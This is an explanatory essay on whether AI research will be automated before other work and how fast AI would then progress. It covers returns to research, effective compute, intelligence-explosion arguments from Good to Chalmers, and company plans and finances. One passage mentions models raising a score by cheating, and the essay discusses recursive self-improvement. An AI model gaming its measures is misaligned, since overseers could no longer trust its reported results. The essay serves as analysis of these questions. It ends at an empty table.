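# Automating AI research first: the returns to research labour in chips, software and architecture, and the pace of AI progress

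## What AI research consists of and how its progress is measured

Artificial intelligence research and development, or AI R&D, is the scientific and engineering work that produces better AI systems. It includes collecting data, developing algorithms and training procedures, designing and manufacturing better hardware, and building tools for models to use, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Until recently people did almost all of this work, but AI systems now do a growing part of it. OpenAI has announced that it wants a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

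AI systems that can do skilled intellectual work could do many kinds of it, and somebody has to decide which they do first. One argument is that they will be used for AI research first, because an extra hour of it is unusually valuable and companies cannot quickly hire more people able to do it. Critics expect other work to come first or to matter more, or they expect shortages of chips and data to keep any speed-up small.

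### From the chip to the running model

Several industries contribute to a new AI model, and each can make it better or cheaper in its own ways. Chip designers decide how a processor uses its transistors. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip, multiplies 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so a company that can train its models on the less precise 8-bit numbers gets nearly double the arithmetic from the same chip.

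The Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures the chips that Nvidia designs, using machines from the Dutch firm ASML that etch the circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. *A Crash Course on AI* calls ASML a chokepoint because many people believe its machines would take decades to copy. Progress in manufacturing mostly means smaller transistors. TSMC reports that its 5-nanometre process fits about 1.8 times as many logic transistors into a given area as its 7-nanometre process.

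The remaining stages need no new chips, and writers on AI progress group them as software. Architecture is the layout of the model. Many recent models use a "mixture of experts", in which a small routing component sends each fragment of text (a token) to a few specialised parts of the network and leaves the rest idle. A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers that hold what it has learned. *Understanding AI* gives the example of a model that has 1 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them per token, so each token needs roughly a thirtieth of the arithmetic that the full network would need.

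AI research also covers training methods and data. The main phase of training adjusts a language model's parameters so that it predicts text better. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that better algorithms cut the training time needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

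After that phase, a model can continue text but does not reliably do what a user asks. Post-training addresses this, for example through instruction tuning, which the Belfer Center at Harvard defines as training on many examples of tasks and correct responses. OpenAI's InstructGPT work of 2022 combined such examples with training on human preferences. Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Much post-training now takes place in simulated environments where a model attempts tasks and receives a score. Toner and colleagues mention an employee of a leading AI company who used AI tools to generate about a thousand such environments.

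Deployment means running the finished model for users. A trillion parameters take up two terabytes of memory at 16 bits each and half a terabyte at 4 bits each, so an engineer who can round them to 4 bits without spoiling the model's answers needs about a quarter as many chips to hold the model. Some such savings can't go much further. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if low-level code already reaches half of a chip's possible speed, better code can at most double that speed. Even so, cheaper deployment is especially important for research, because a company that halves the cost of running a model can use twice as many copies of it to do research.

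### What goes into the research

Toner and colleagues divide the human part of the work between the two main jobs at AI companies. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide which projects get computing power. Research engineers write the code for experiments, monitor them for crashes, fix bugs, find efficiency gains and build datasets. The jobs overlap in practice, and there is little data on how researchers divide their time.

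People are the first input to research. The second is experimental compute, the computation used for trials rather than for the final training run of a released model. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10 per cent. The third input is inference compute for AI researchers. Inference is the running of a trained model, and when the model writes code or plans experiments, this compute supplies research labour. This input was small until recently, and no company publishes what it spends on it, though OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.

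### Three measures of progress

Hardware quality is the amount of computation that a dollar of chips provides. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training computation needed to reach a given level of capability. If a model took 300 units of computation to train last year, and better methods can train an equally capable one with 100 units today, efficiency has tripled.

Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Suppose the team that tripled its efficiency also gets twice the chips. Its effective compute is now six times what it was. With last year's methods, the team would have needed six times its original number of chips to train an equally good model. Better hardware increases the physical computation a budget can buy, so if chips give twice the computation per dollar, the team can double its physical computation without spending more.

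The multiplication is valid only if a better method helps by the same factor at every scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic progress has been faster for the largest models than for small ones, so a factor measured on a small model may be wrong for a large one. Effective compute also describes only what went into a model, so its capabilities need a separate measure. Two common measures, both with known flaws, are the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score, and the time horizon from the research organisation METR, which rates models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a person.

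An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one input changes by 1 per cent and the other inputs stay fixed. If 1 per cent more researchers produce 0.5 per cent more discoveries a month, the elasticity of discoveries with respect to researchers is 0.5. For large changes, the elasticity acts as an exponent, so doubling the researchers multiplies discoveries by 2 to the power 0.5, or about 1.4. Elasticities multiply along a chain of causes. If 1 per cent more algorithmic efficiency makes models 0.5 per cent more capable, and 1 per cent more capability brings 0.8 per cent more discoveries, then 1 per cent more efficiency brings 0.4 per cent more discoveries by that route.

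Twice as many researchers make less than twice as many discoveries, partly because of the parallelisation penalty, which arises when people working at the same time duplicate each other's efforts or wait for each other's results. The returns to research, written r, are the number of times a technology's performance doubles for each doubling of the total research effort ever put into it. If r is 2, doubling that effort makes the technology four times as good, while if r is one half, the effort must quadruple for performance to double. The elasticity of substitution measures how well one input can replace another. If it is zero, researchers and compute are useful only in fixed proportions, so adding researchers without adding chips achieves nothing. If it is very high, a company short of chips can make up for them with more researchers. Uplift is the gain in a person's or team's research output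 from using AI. A team with an uplift of two gets twice as much done, but AI progress as a whole may speed up by much less if the same supply of chips still limits experiments.

### Feedback, automation, acceleration and explosion

"Recursive self-improvement" is the usual name for AI that improves AI, but writers use it to mean different things. The *Technical primer* published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2026 reserves it for research that needs no human intervention. Others apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement. Cunningham and colleagues largely avoid the phrase and define four separate concepts instead.

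A feedback loop exists when a system's outputs later become its inputs. Most technologies meet this weak condition. For example, engineers use existing computers to design new ones. AI has had such a loop for a long time.

The paper defines full automation by what AI can do rather than by who does the work. By this definition, research is fully automated once AI can make technological improvements on its own that at least equal those of human researchers, at equal cost. A company might reach that point and still employ people, because of regulation or because organisations change slowly.

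Self-sustaining acceleration occurs when AI progress keeps speeding up even though the inputs from outside the loop, human researchers and chips, do not grow. Cunningham and colleagues derive a test for it, based on how the amount of algorithmic efficiency that researchers add each month responds to the level already reached. If the total elasticity, counting every route by which the level affects the monthly addition, is above one, growth speeds up. At exactly one, growth is steady and exponential, and below one it slows.

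AI can help with AI research while progress still slows, as an example with invented numbers shows. If the direct effect of past progress on new progress is 0.4, and the route through more capable AI adds the 0.4 worked out above, the total is 0.8. When efficiency doubles, the monthly addition then rises by a factor of only about 1.74, so the percentage growth rate falls by 13 per cent. If AI were twice as useful to research, so that 1 per cent more capability brought 1.6 per cent more discoveries, the total would be 1.2, and each doubling of efficiency would raise the growth rate by about 15 per cent. These elasticities can change over time, so an acceleration can begin and later stop.

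Full automation is not part of the test. Progress could accelerate with people still in the laboratory, provided their number does not have to grow, and full automation could arrive without acceleration. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) accept that automating everything might only continue the present trend, possibly because of compute bottlenecks or diminishing returns. In most industries that economists have studied, steady progress has required an ever larger research effort, and AI labour might all go towards supplying that increase.

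Cunningham and colleagues define an intelligence explosion mathematically, as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, quotes a version by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, of an old argument about computer speed that shows how this could happen in theory. Suppose that computing speed doubles after every two years of design work, and that the designers are themselves programs running on the newest computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on. These intervals add up to four years, by which time there have been infinitely many doublings. Physical limits rule this out, as Chalmers notes, and most people use "intelligence explosion" more loosely, to mean a self-sustaining acceleration strong enough to produce very large gains in capability in a short time.

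### Good's argument and its missing step

The term "intelligence explosion" comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

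The first part of the argument is sound given the definition. A machine that outdoes people at everything intellectual outdoes them at AI research, which is full automation, and its designs feed back into the next machine. But an explosion also requires each machine to improve on its predecessor by enough, and quickly enough, for the gains to build up. The passage contains no argument that this would happen, only the word "unquestionably", and it leaves out the possibility that later improvements might be harder to find than earlier ones.

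The physicist B. V. Bowden said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains the usual way. Good replied that if anyone could build such a machine, they could probably make it ultraintelligent at double the cost. This guess covers only the returns on the first step past human level, not the cost of later steps.

Chalmers supplied the missing premise, which he called the proportionality thesis. It holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation of machines is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, the forty-ninth is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. But Chalmers also describes how the thesis could fail. A 10 per cent gain might allow only a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then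 2.5 per cent, and so on. The total gain would then never exceed about 21 per cent, even if machines did all the designing. The thesis would also fail if more intelligent machines were not better designers, or if intelligence had an upper limit not far above the human level.

Good's reasoning therefore cannot settle how fast AI would progress if AI labour went to AI research. Good also assumes that the machines would be used to design machines, which leaves open whether AI labour will go to AI research first.

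## The case that AI research will be automated first

Good assumed that ultraintelligent machines would design better machines. In a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, Carl Shulman, a researcher who has advised the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave economic reasons to expect this to happen, and to happen early.

### From a small workforce to a loop

Shulman's argument starts from how few people drive AI progress. He counted low tens of thousands designing chips at Nvidia and more than 70,000 people at TSMC, plus others at suppliers such as ASML. In AI research, DeepMind had about a thousand people, OpenAI a few hundred and Anthropic fewer. Including the laboratories at Facebook and elsewhere, the total was thousands or tens of thousands. He wanted to count only people who develop new methods, such as the inventors of the transformer, the architecture behind today's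 language models, and not people who tidy a data set for one business. AI companies have grown since 2023, but the group is still tiny compared with the world's workforce. AI labour equal to 100,000 people would barely affect the whole economy, but it would multiply the number of AI researchers several times over.

The work of these people is also very valuable. Shulman noted that a typical software engineer can earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and the best earn millions, then asked what a chip could earn if it ran an AI as good as the best of them. A chip can work all 168 hours of the week, about four times as long as a person. If it matched an engineer who earns a little over two million dollars a year, it would earn close to 10 million, enough to cover its price of tens of thousands of dollars within days.

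Companies can copy AI workers, which they cannot do with people. Nvidia would struggle to hire thousands of extra first-rate engineers quickly, and a new researcher with a doctorate has spent about twenty years in education. Once a company has trained a model, every copy benefits from that training. The copies still need chips to run on, so the number of AI workers depends on how many chips the company has and how efficiently its software uses them. With twice as many chips, the company can run twice as many copies and assign them to different problems, or train a larger and more capable model.

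Software improvements have a further advantage, which Shulman considered the most important. A company can install them on every chip it already owns, whereas a better chip design helps only chips made afterwards. Suppose a company runs 100,000 copies of an AI researcher, and one of them finds a way to run the same model with half the arithmetic. After installing the change, the company can run 200,000 copies on the same chips. Shulman therefore expected software to lead and chip design to matter less. Some software gains take longer, because a better architecture or training method does not help until the company has trained a new model with it.

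The improved AI then does the next round of research. Shulman thought the rounds would get faster, because past doublings of research effort in computing had each produced several doublings of performance. He added that if research needs an input AI cannot supply, that input eventually becomes the bottleneck.

### A start well below human level

Shulman thought an intelligence explosion would be far advanced by the time an AI could match a human researcher, so it "has to start with something weaker than that." Chip factories were producing tens of millions of advanced processors a year. If each one could do the work of 40 existing researchers, by working around the clock with more knowledge and focus than any person has, the research workforce would jump from tens of thousands to the equivalent of hundreds of millions.

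Weak AI models can be useful workers because they are cheap to run. A company could replace one person with thousands of runs of a weak model. It could ask the model the same question many times and take the majority answer, or have the model search through many options, as DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo did. It could also have the model write programming problems with tests for the solutions, attempt the problems, and learn from the attempts that pass. Shulman pointed out that an AI could write a billion programming problems, which OpenAI's staff would never do by hand.

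Doing far more of just a few tasks brings limited gains, as Shulman himself explained in a later interview, 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*. Employers once paid people known as computers to do arithmetic. Machines now do billions of times as much arithmetic, but the economic gain has been far smaller because the other work needed to make use of it did not grow at the same rate. The same could happen in AI research if models produced vast amounts of code but people still had to decide which experiments were worth running.

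For this reason, Shulman wanted to know how much AI raises research output overall. Xerox's fax machines might have made office work, including Xerox's own, 0.1 per cent more productive, but no explosive growth followed. He suggested watching for the point when AI contributes about as much as the human researchers do and raises their productivity by 50 to 100 per cent. He assumed that better software was doubling effective compute every eight months. If progress is proportional to research output, a 50 per cent boost shortens the doubling time to a little over five months, and a 100 per cent boost shortens it to four. The resulting better models might then give a 200 per cent boost, which would cut the doubling time to under three months.

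By some measures AI companies have reached this point. In November 2026 METR published an assessment of progress at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and concluded that AI's own work probably accounted for most of the increase. AI's contribution would then be an increase of more than 50 per cent, which is within Shulman's range. But METR's estimate runs from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, and at the low end AI might have contributed an increase of only 15 or 20 per cent. The two measures also differ, because METR estimated the pace of progress, while Shulman was talking about researchers' productivity, which would have to rise by more than the pace does if a shortage of chips holds up their experiments.

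### Three separate premises

Even if all of this is right, it does not follow that AI labour will go to AI research before it goes anywhere else. That prediction combines three premises, and any of them could be true while the others are false:

- **Returns to society.** An extra hour of AI research benefits the world more than an extra hour of other work.
- **Returns to the firm.** A company that owns capable AI expects to gain more by using it for research than by selling its labour to customers.
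- **Early feasibility.** AI becomes able to do a large part of AI research before it can do most other skilled work.

Returns to society are a poor guide to what companies will do, because companies do not collect all the benefits of their research. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and Google's rivals built their businesses on it. Research can also benefit a company more than it benefits the public. A company might spend a billion dollars to get six months ahead of a competitor and take its customers, while the public gains only a slightly better model. If AI cannot yet do the research, high returns of either kind only lead to high salaries for the people who can.

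Shulman's points about the small workforce, the installed chips and the loop are reasons to think the returns are large, both for society and for the firm. The case for the firm is stronger when a discovery lets it do more with its own chips, because that saves money immediately, whatever its rivals do later. How much the firm gains from later rounds of the loop depends on whether it can keep its methods secret. Only his account of cheap, weak workers concerns feasibility. It shows how AI could contribute to research early, but not that it would contribute less to law or accounting.

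### Why a company would use its AI for research

The simplest argument that research is a company's most profitable use of AI comes from wages. In a 2021 written exchange with Yudkowsky, Shulman listed industries that AI could transform without much resistance from regulators, including warehousing, finance and restaurants. He added that AI this capable would make the pay of AI and chip researchers "super high", which would draw much of the AI labour into the intelligence explosion. A wage is roughly what an employer will pay for one more hour of someone's work. If an hour on a chip can replace either an hour of research or an hour of taking restaurant orders, the chip's owner makes more from the research. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman said that millions of Americans in management, law, medicine and engineering earn over 100 dollars an hour, while new researchers at OpenAI earn over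 1,000.

This argument about returns to the firm has a gap. The wage is the price of one more hour of research when hours are scarce, but copying AI researchers would make hours plentiful. Ten thousand researchers paid two million dollars each would cost 20 billion dollars a year. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Shulman put wages across the world economy at 50 to 70 trillion. The market for other work is thousands of times larger, so a company will use most of its AI labour for research only if the millionth extra hour of research is still worth a lot. High pay also doesn't show that AI can do the work. AI researchers may be expensive partly because machines have not been able to do their job.

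Shulman himself expected commercial uses of AI to come early. In the 2021 exchange he thought that less general AI would probably produce a good deal of economic value before any explosion. He also warned that the weaknesses that kept AI from fully automating AI research would limit it in other industries too, to varying degrees. In 2023 he described companies paying for each larger model with the revenue they expected from search, self-driving cars and software engineering.

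Companies are short of chips, so they have to choose between using them for research and using them to serve customers. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asked 25 researchers about this choice in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were academics. Researchers in ten of the interviews pointed out that a chip serving customers is unavailable for research. One former employee of a leading company guessed that $100,000 of computing might do research that would cost $1 million in salaries. If that is roughly right, a company would have to charge customers ten times the cost of the computing before selling it became the better use.

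Competition also gives companies a reason to put AI research first. Twelve interviews included the argument that a company selling a model capable of AI research also makes it available to competitors. By keeping the model internal, the company protects its lead and can use that lead to get further ahead. This incentive exists whether or not society benefits, and several of the researchers worried that the first company or country to automate AI research would gain too much power.

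But competition also gives companies a reason to sell. They depend on investors who want to see revenue, a point that came up in ten interviews, and one start-up founder said that the labs "need to raise another $20 billion every year". A researcher at a leading company thought that AI developers would do better by trading with other industries, because they know far less about every other field than about their own. Of the 20 people who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep research-capable models to themselves, four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or on governments. The paper's abstract gives a higher count, 17 of 25, for the vaguer expectation that companies or governments would increasingly reserve such systems for their own use. A company can also sell a smaller model while its own researchers use the best one.

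### What the companies say they want

The leading companies have said openly that they want AI to do AI research. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced in October 2025 that the company hoped to have an "intern-level" AI research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. He called these goals the "core thrust" of its research programme, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). OpenAI reported in September 2026, in *Research acceleration* (2026), that it had met the intern goal. It defines an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It still plans to have the full researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028.

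Other companies have related aims. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a company that is handing a growing share of AI development to its AI systems, but adds that a system able to build its own successor is "not inevitable". Clark (2026) lists several more companies in *Automating AI Research*. Google DeepMind, which he considers the most cautious of the three big developers, says only that people should automate alignment research, the study of how to make AI act as intended, "when feasible". A start-up called Recursive Superintelligence has raised 500 million dollars to automate AI research, and another, Mirendil, wants to build systems that excel at it.

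Such statements are good evidence of what these companies' leaders believe about returns to the firm. They also make the prediction partly self-fulfilling, because a stated priority attracts money and talent. They are weaker evidence of feasibility, since a company raising money has reason to sound confident, though OpenAI did announce its intern goal a year ahead and report meeting it on time. OpenAI also argues that automated research could bring returns to society by making advanced AI cheaper for everyone and helping to solve alignment, but it says in the same post that rapid self-improvement is not necessarily something to pursue.

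### Why AI might be able to do it early

AI research is a convenient target for automation partly because many of its results are quick to check. One such result is a new kernel, the low-level code that carries out an operation such as matrix multiplication on a particular chip. An engineer can test it by comparing its output and speed with the old kernel's. A proposed medicine, by contrast, has to go through trials in patients. Clark accepts that quick checking makes kernels unusually suitable for AI to work on, so success there may not carry over to the rest of research.

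Two results that he cites show the difference. Anthropic asks its models to make a small training program run as fast as possible. A person needs four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of 2.9 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved 52 times in April 2026. AI systems found PostTrainBench harder. In this test, they post-train small language models. The best systems scored 25 to 28 per cent that month, while the versions made by human researchers scored 51 per cent. A computer can score both tests automatically, so a task that is quick to check is not necessarily easy for AI.

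AI research may also be automated early because AI developers know their own job best. The forum post *AI development as the first fully-automated job* starts from the intuition that AI development should be the last job to go, since an AI that could do it could then automate all the others. It concludes otherwise because current methods need large amounts of data about a job. In other fields, AI developers would have to get that data from workers who may fear for their livelihoods and stall, whereas they already automate whatever parts of their own job they can. This is a guess about behaviour, but it fits OpenAI's experience, where the use of coding agents has grown faster among researchers than among other teams. AI research also faces fewer legal barriers. Shulman remarked in 2021 that the internal work of software development is almost entirely unregulated, whereas in medicine and legal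 services a licensed person may have to relay the machine's advice.

Most of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected automation to come through programming. Seventeen described a path on which AI first speeds up coding, then takes over parts of a research project, and finally runs whole projects by itself. One scientist at a leading company argued that a model that is very good at coding is "almost already very good" at machine-learning research. Others saw a larger gap between coding and research. In 15 interviews, researchers distinguished running experiments from having or judging ideas, and they often expected the work on ideas to be harder to automate. A doctoral student pointed out that nobody can reliably recognise a revolutionary idea in advance, which makes it difficult to train a model to produce one.

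Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw obstacles that would take new concepts to overcome. The company researchers have watched several generations of models overturn earlier objections. But people who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join those companies, and some academics said that colleagues would think them cranks for raising the subject. The sample cannot settle who is right, because only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and the study recruited many of them because they had published on self-improving AI or because another participant suggested them. The participants' reasons are more useful than the head counts, and the interviews predate a year of fast progress.

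Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks AI can advance a long way without brilliant ideas. The field has had a few, such as the transformer, but he says it mostly advances when people enlarge a system that works, see what breaks, and fix it. In May 2026 he judged that AI could already automate much of AI engineering, perhaps all of it, but was unsure how much of the remaining research it could do. He put the chance of AI research with no human involvement, meaning an AI that could plausibly build its own successor, at 60 per cent or more by the end of 2028. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reports that he gave 30 per cent for 2027. By October he considered it evident that the early stages of the singularity were under way (Clark 2026, *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*).

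Clark's standard is stricter than OpenAI's, since OpenAI plans for human supervision, and much stricter than Shulman's 50 to 100 per cent boost. It also concerns only feasibility. A date for automated AI research does not show whether accountants or lawyers will have been automated by then.

Dwarkesh Patel, who had interviewed Shulman in 2023, expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers first and the best experts in every field soon afterwards. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), published in November, he expects the first within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the second by 2030. Early in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. He changed his mind because of mathematics, where AI had gone within three years from failing at four-digit addition to solving, in 88 hours, a Millennium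 Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize.

The philosopher Toby Ord objected that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or opening new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, and that AI research depends on it even less. Mathematicians want understanding, and often value a proof for the theory it inspires. An AI company mainly wants to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model better. He argues that working through thousands of small conjectures would do little for mathematics, but that the equivalent in machine learning would be enormously valuable.

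After the essay appeared, Cindy Wu objected that the hard part is deciding what to measure. Researchers have to turn a vague aim into a score that a model can't raise by cheating, and she thinks this is most of the work of building general AI. Patel (2026) answers in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that good scores already exist. Developers can measure how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, or how many open mathematical problems it solves. His reply is convincing for the main phase of training, which directly improves text prediction. It is less convincing for post-training, where a company wants helpful and honest answers, and people must first decide what counts as helpful or honest.

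Patel does not think today's AI is close to replacing most workers. He calls GPT-6 a narrow system that can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't do his video editor's job. He expects AI research to be automated first because it resembles the narrow, checkable work that such systems do best. He expects other jobs to follow because discoveries in AI tend to be general. Researchers invented the transformer to improve machine translation, but it also worked for images. They developed reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, on school mathematics and simple programming, and these models are now useful in many other fields. If automated researchers' discoveries were less general, AI could become very good at improving its own test scores and still be unable to do jobs such as video editing.

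## The case that other work will come first

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect AI to take over a large share of ordinary jobs before it can do the whole of a researcher's job. They set out the argument in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, published in 2025 by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. They were disagreeing with the heads of three leading AI companies, Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind) and Sam Altman (OpenAI), who had all put scientific research at or near the top of the ways AI would benefit people.

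Erdil and Barnett discuss all R&D, including medicine and biology, and treat AI research as a special case. They accept that fully automating R&D, and nothing else, would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual economic growth. But they think a technology that could do this would be worth more doing other work.

### How much research adds to growth

Output per hour worked in the United States grew by about 1.9 per cent a year between 1988 and 2022. Using official statistics, Erdil and Barnett attribute about 0.2 percentage points of this to privately funded R&D. They estimate that public R&D contributed about as much, for a total of 0.4 points, or roughly 20 per cent of the growth. About half came from capital deepening, meaning that each worker had more machines, buildings and equipment to work with. Better management, practice on the job and the spread of known methods explain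 much of the rest.

They conclude that AI should do whatever the economy now pays most for, which is ordinary labour. They put the elasticity of US output with respect to labour at about 0.6, so 1 per cent more labour brings about 0.6 per cent more output. The elasticity for R&D is probably about a fifth of that. Even if R&D explained all the productivity growth that capital does not, an assumption they consider unsupported, its elasticity would be about 0.3, half that of labour. They add that the US spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour.

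These figures compare totals, but someone with limited AI labour would want to know the return per hour. Adding 1 per cent to all labour takes about 20 times as much labour, measured by pay, as adding 1 per cent to research labour. If it raises output only five times as much, a dollar's worth of labour adds about four times as much output in research as elsewhere. This comparison is rough, because research also needs laboratories and equipment and its benefits arrive late, but it suggests that the first AI workers would do the most good in research. The advantage would shrink as their numbers grew, because research is a small field and each further worker would add less. Erdil and Barnett's conclusion is therefore more convincing once AI labour is plentiful than before then.

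They also argue that companies capture only part of the value of their research, though this matters less for software improvements that a company can use on its own chips. If researchers' effort were the only input, Erdil and Barnett would consider it about as likely as not that AI could keep speeding up its own software progress on a fixed stock of chips. But they think this unlikely in practice, because researchers also need to run experiments, and more experiments need more chips.

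### What a researcher's job requires

Erdil and Barnett judged that an AI using abstract reasoning alone, meaning language, logic, mathematics and code, could do only six of 14 tasks in a medical scientist's job. They were testing the idea that scientists were likely to be among the first people replaced by reasoning models, which by early 2025 were improving quickly at mathematics and code. The tasks came from O*NET, a US government survey of occupations. The six included writing articles and applying for grants, but only one of the five most important tasks was among them. The other four included handling toxic materials safely and preparing tissue samples.

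Erdil and Barnett then asked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, to sort the tasks of 12 research occupations. Much of the work again required physical presence or complex computer use. They concluded that an AI able to do a researcher's entire job would have to operate ordinary software, work with a team, keep a complex project on course for a long time and handle equipment. They argue that an AI with those skills could already do many routine jobs, such as those of retail workers, estate agents and IT professionals.

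The medical example applies only partly to AI research. AI researchers do nearly all their work on computers, so an AI would not need a body to replace them, but the points about long projects and teamwork still apply. Dwarkesh Patel, who expects AI research to be automated first, agrees that such abilities matter in ordinary jobs. In his response to critics, he says he has argued for a year and a half that today's models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. He disagrees with Erdil and Barnett about whether AI research needs those abilities too. AI's success in mathematics cannot settle this disagreement, because mathematics is about as close to pure abstract reasoning as research gets, and Erdil and Barnett expected reasoning models to do well at that.

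Each side could also be partly right. Cunningham and colleagues model this outcome by separating narrow capabilities, which help to find better algorithms, from broad capabilities, which produce economic output. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research, so algorithms could improve faster and faster while economic output did not accelerate at all. This might happen if AI surpassed people at optimising algorithms but lacked the data to learn other practical work. Computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation tasks. However, Cunningham and colleagues call the clean separation a strong simplification. They expect progress on easily checked tasks to have some economic effect, and that progress could later spread to work that is harder to check.

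### Erdil's forecasts and Kokotajlo's reply

Erdil now expects full automation much sooner than he once did. In 2025, when he was launching Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, he gave Patel an interview with a section headed "AGI will take another 3 decades". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. By November 2026 Erdil was a researcher at Google DeepMind, and his median date for full automation was 2040. That is about fifteen years earlier than the 2025 forecast, though the two may not describe exactly the same event.

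Erdil gave the newer forecast in a debate with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*. In his introduction to *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) says they disagreed mainly about the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. He puts Erdil's estimate at about 20 per cent and Kokotajlo's at more than 50 per cent.

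Erdil gave a 10 to 20 per cent chance that, over the next three years, AI would improve its own software on a fixed pool of chips in a loop lasting long enough to fit something like ten years of progress into six months. He did not think the evidence justified a high probability. For 2027 he predicted AI that could beat any video game on the online shop Steam, and robots that could fold laundry at about human speed. Both would be progress in the broad skills that he and Barnett considered necessary for replacing researchers, though neither would be a breakthrough in AI research.

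Kokotajlo replied that companies are close to automating the whole AI research process, and that this is slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027. Progress would then probably accelerate a lot. Today's limitations, such as models' need for large amounts of data to learn, would "melt away relatively quickly", and AI would learn fast from all sorts of experience.

If he is right, AI would gain broad skills from automated research and would not need them beforehand. Erdil and Barnett's list of a researcher's skills would then be a poor guide to the order of events. But the reply holds only if AI systems with today's limitations can already do AI research. If AI research requires as much learning on the job as accounting does, it cannot be automated until AI can learn that way. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that their probabilities were not hugely different, and that either one was high enough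 for society to need a plan.

### Who pays for the chips

Erdil and Barnett expect AI progress to come mainly from building more computing infrastructure and less from research effort alone. Ordinary customers provide much of the money for that infrastructure. Cunningham and colleagues describe how a company earns more revenue from a more capable model and spends it on chips and data for the next one. They regard it as self-evident that this is already happening.

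Anthropic's finances show how quickly customers can replace investors in paying for an AI company's compute. In October 2026 the company filed an S-1, the document US regulators require before a company sells shares to the public. *AI: Anthropic's S-1* (Parekh, 2026) reports that in the first quarter of 2025 Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue, so it needed investors to make up the difference. By the second quarter of 2026 it was spending 48 cents. Its quarterly revenue had risen from $376 million to $11.6 billion, and it made an operating profit of $974 million.

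Anthropic still depends on investors' confidence to pay for future chips. It raised $110.8 billion in the first half of 2026, almost seven times its revenue, and its compute commitments come to about $800 billion. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that these commitments would put heavy pressure on its profit margins if demand slowed. Its investors presumably expect to be repaid eventually with revenue from customers.

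Anthropic also expects to need research to keep its customers. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and that the company says it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. Customers may therefore pay for the chips without getting most of the AI labour.

### Choosing between customers and research

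A company decides how to use its next chip by comparing what it would itself gain from each use, not by how much ordinary work is worth to the whole economy. An example with invented numbers shows how the comparison works.

Suppose that a company has 100,000 chips, and that each one earns $40,000 a year by serving customers. The company could move 10,000 of them to automated research for a year, which would cost it $400 million in lost revenue. The automated researchers find a way for every chip to serve 15 per cent more customers. The following year, the company returns all its chips to customers and earns an extra 15 per cent of $4 billion, or $600 million. Research was the better use. With different assumptions, the company would do better to serve customers:

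| Assumption | Revenue lost in the first year | Extra revenue in the second year | Better use |
|---|---|---|---|
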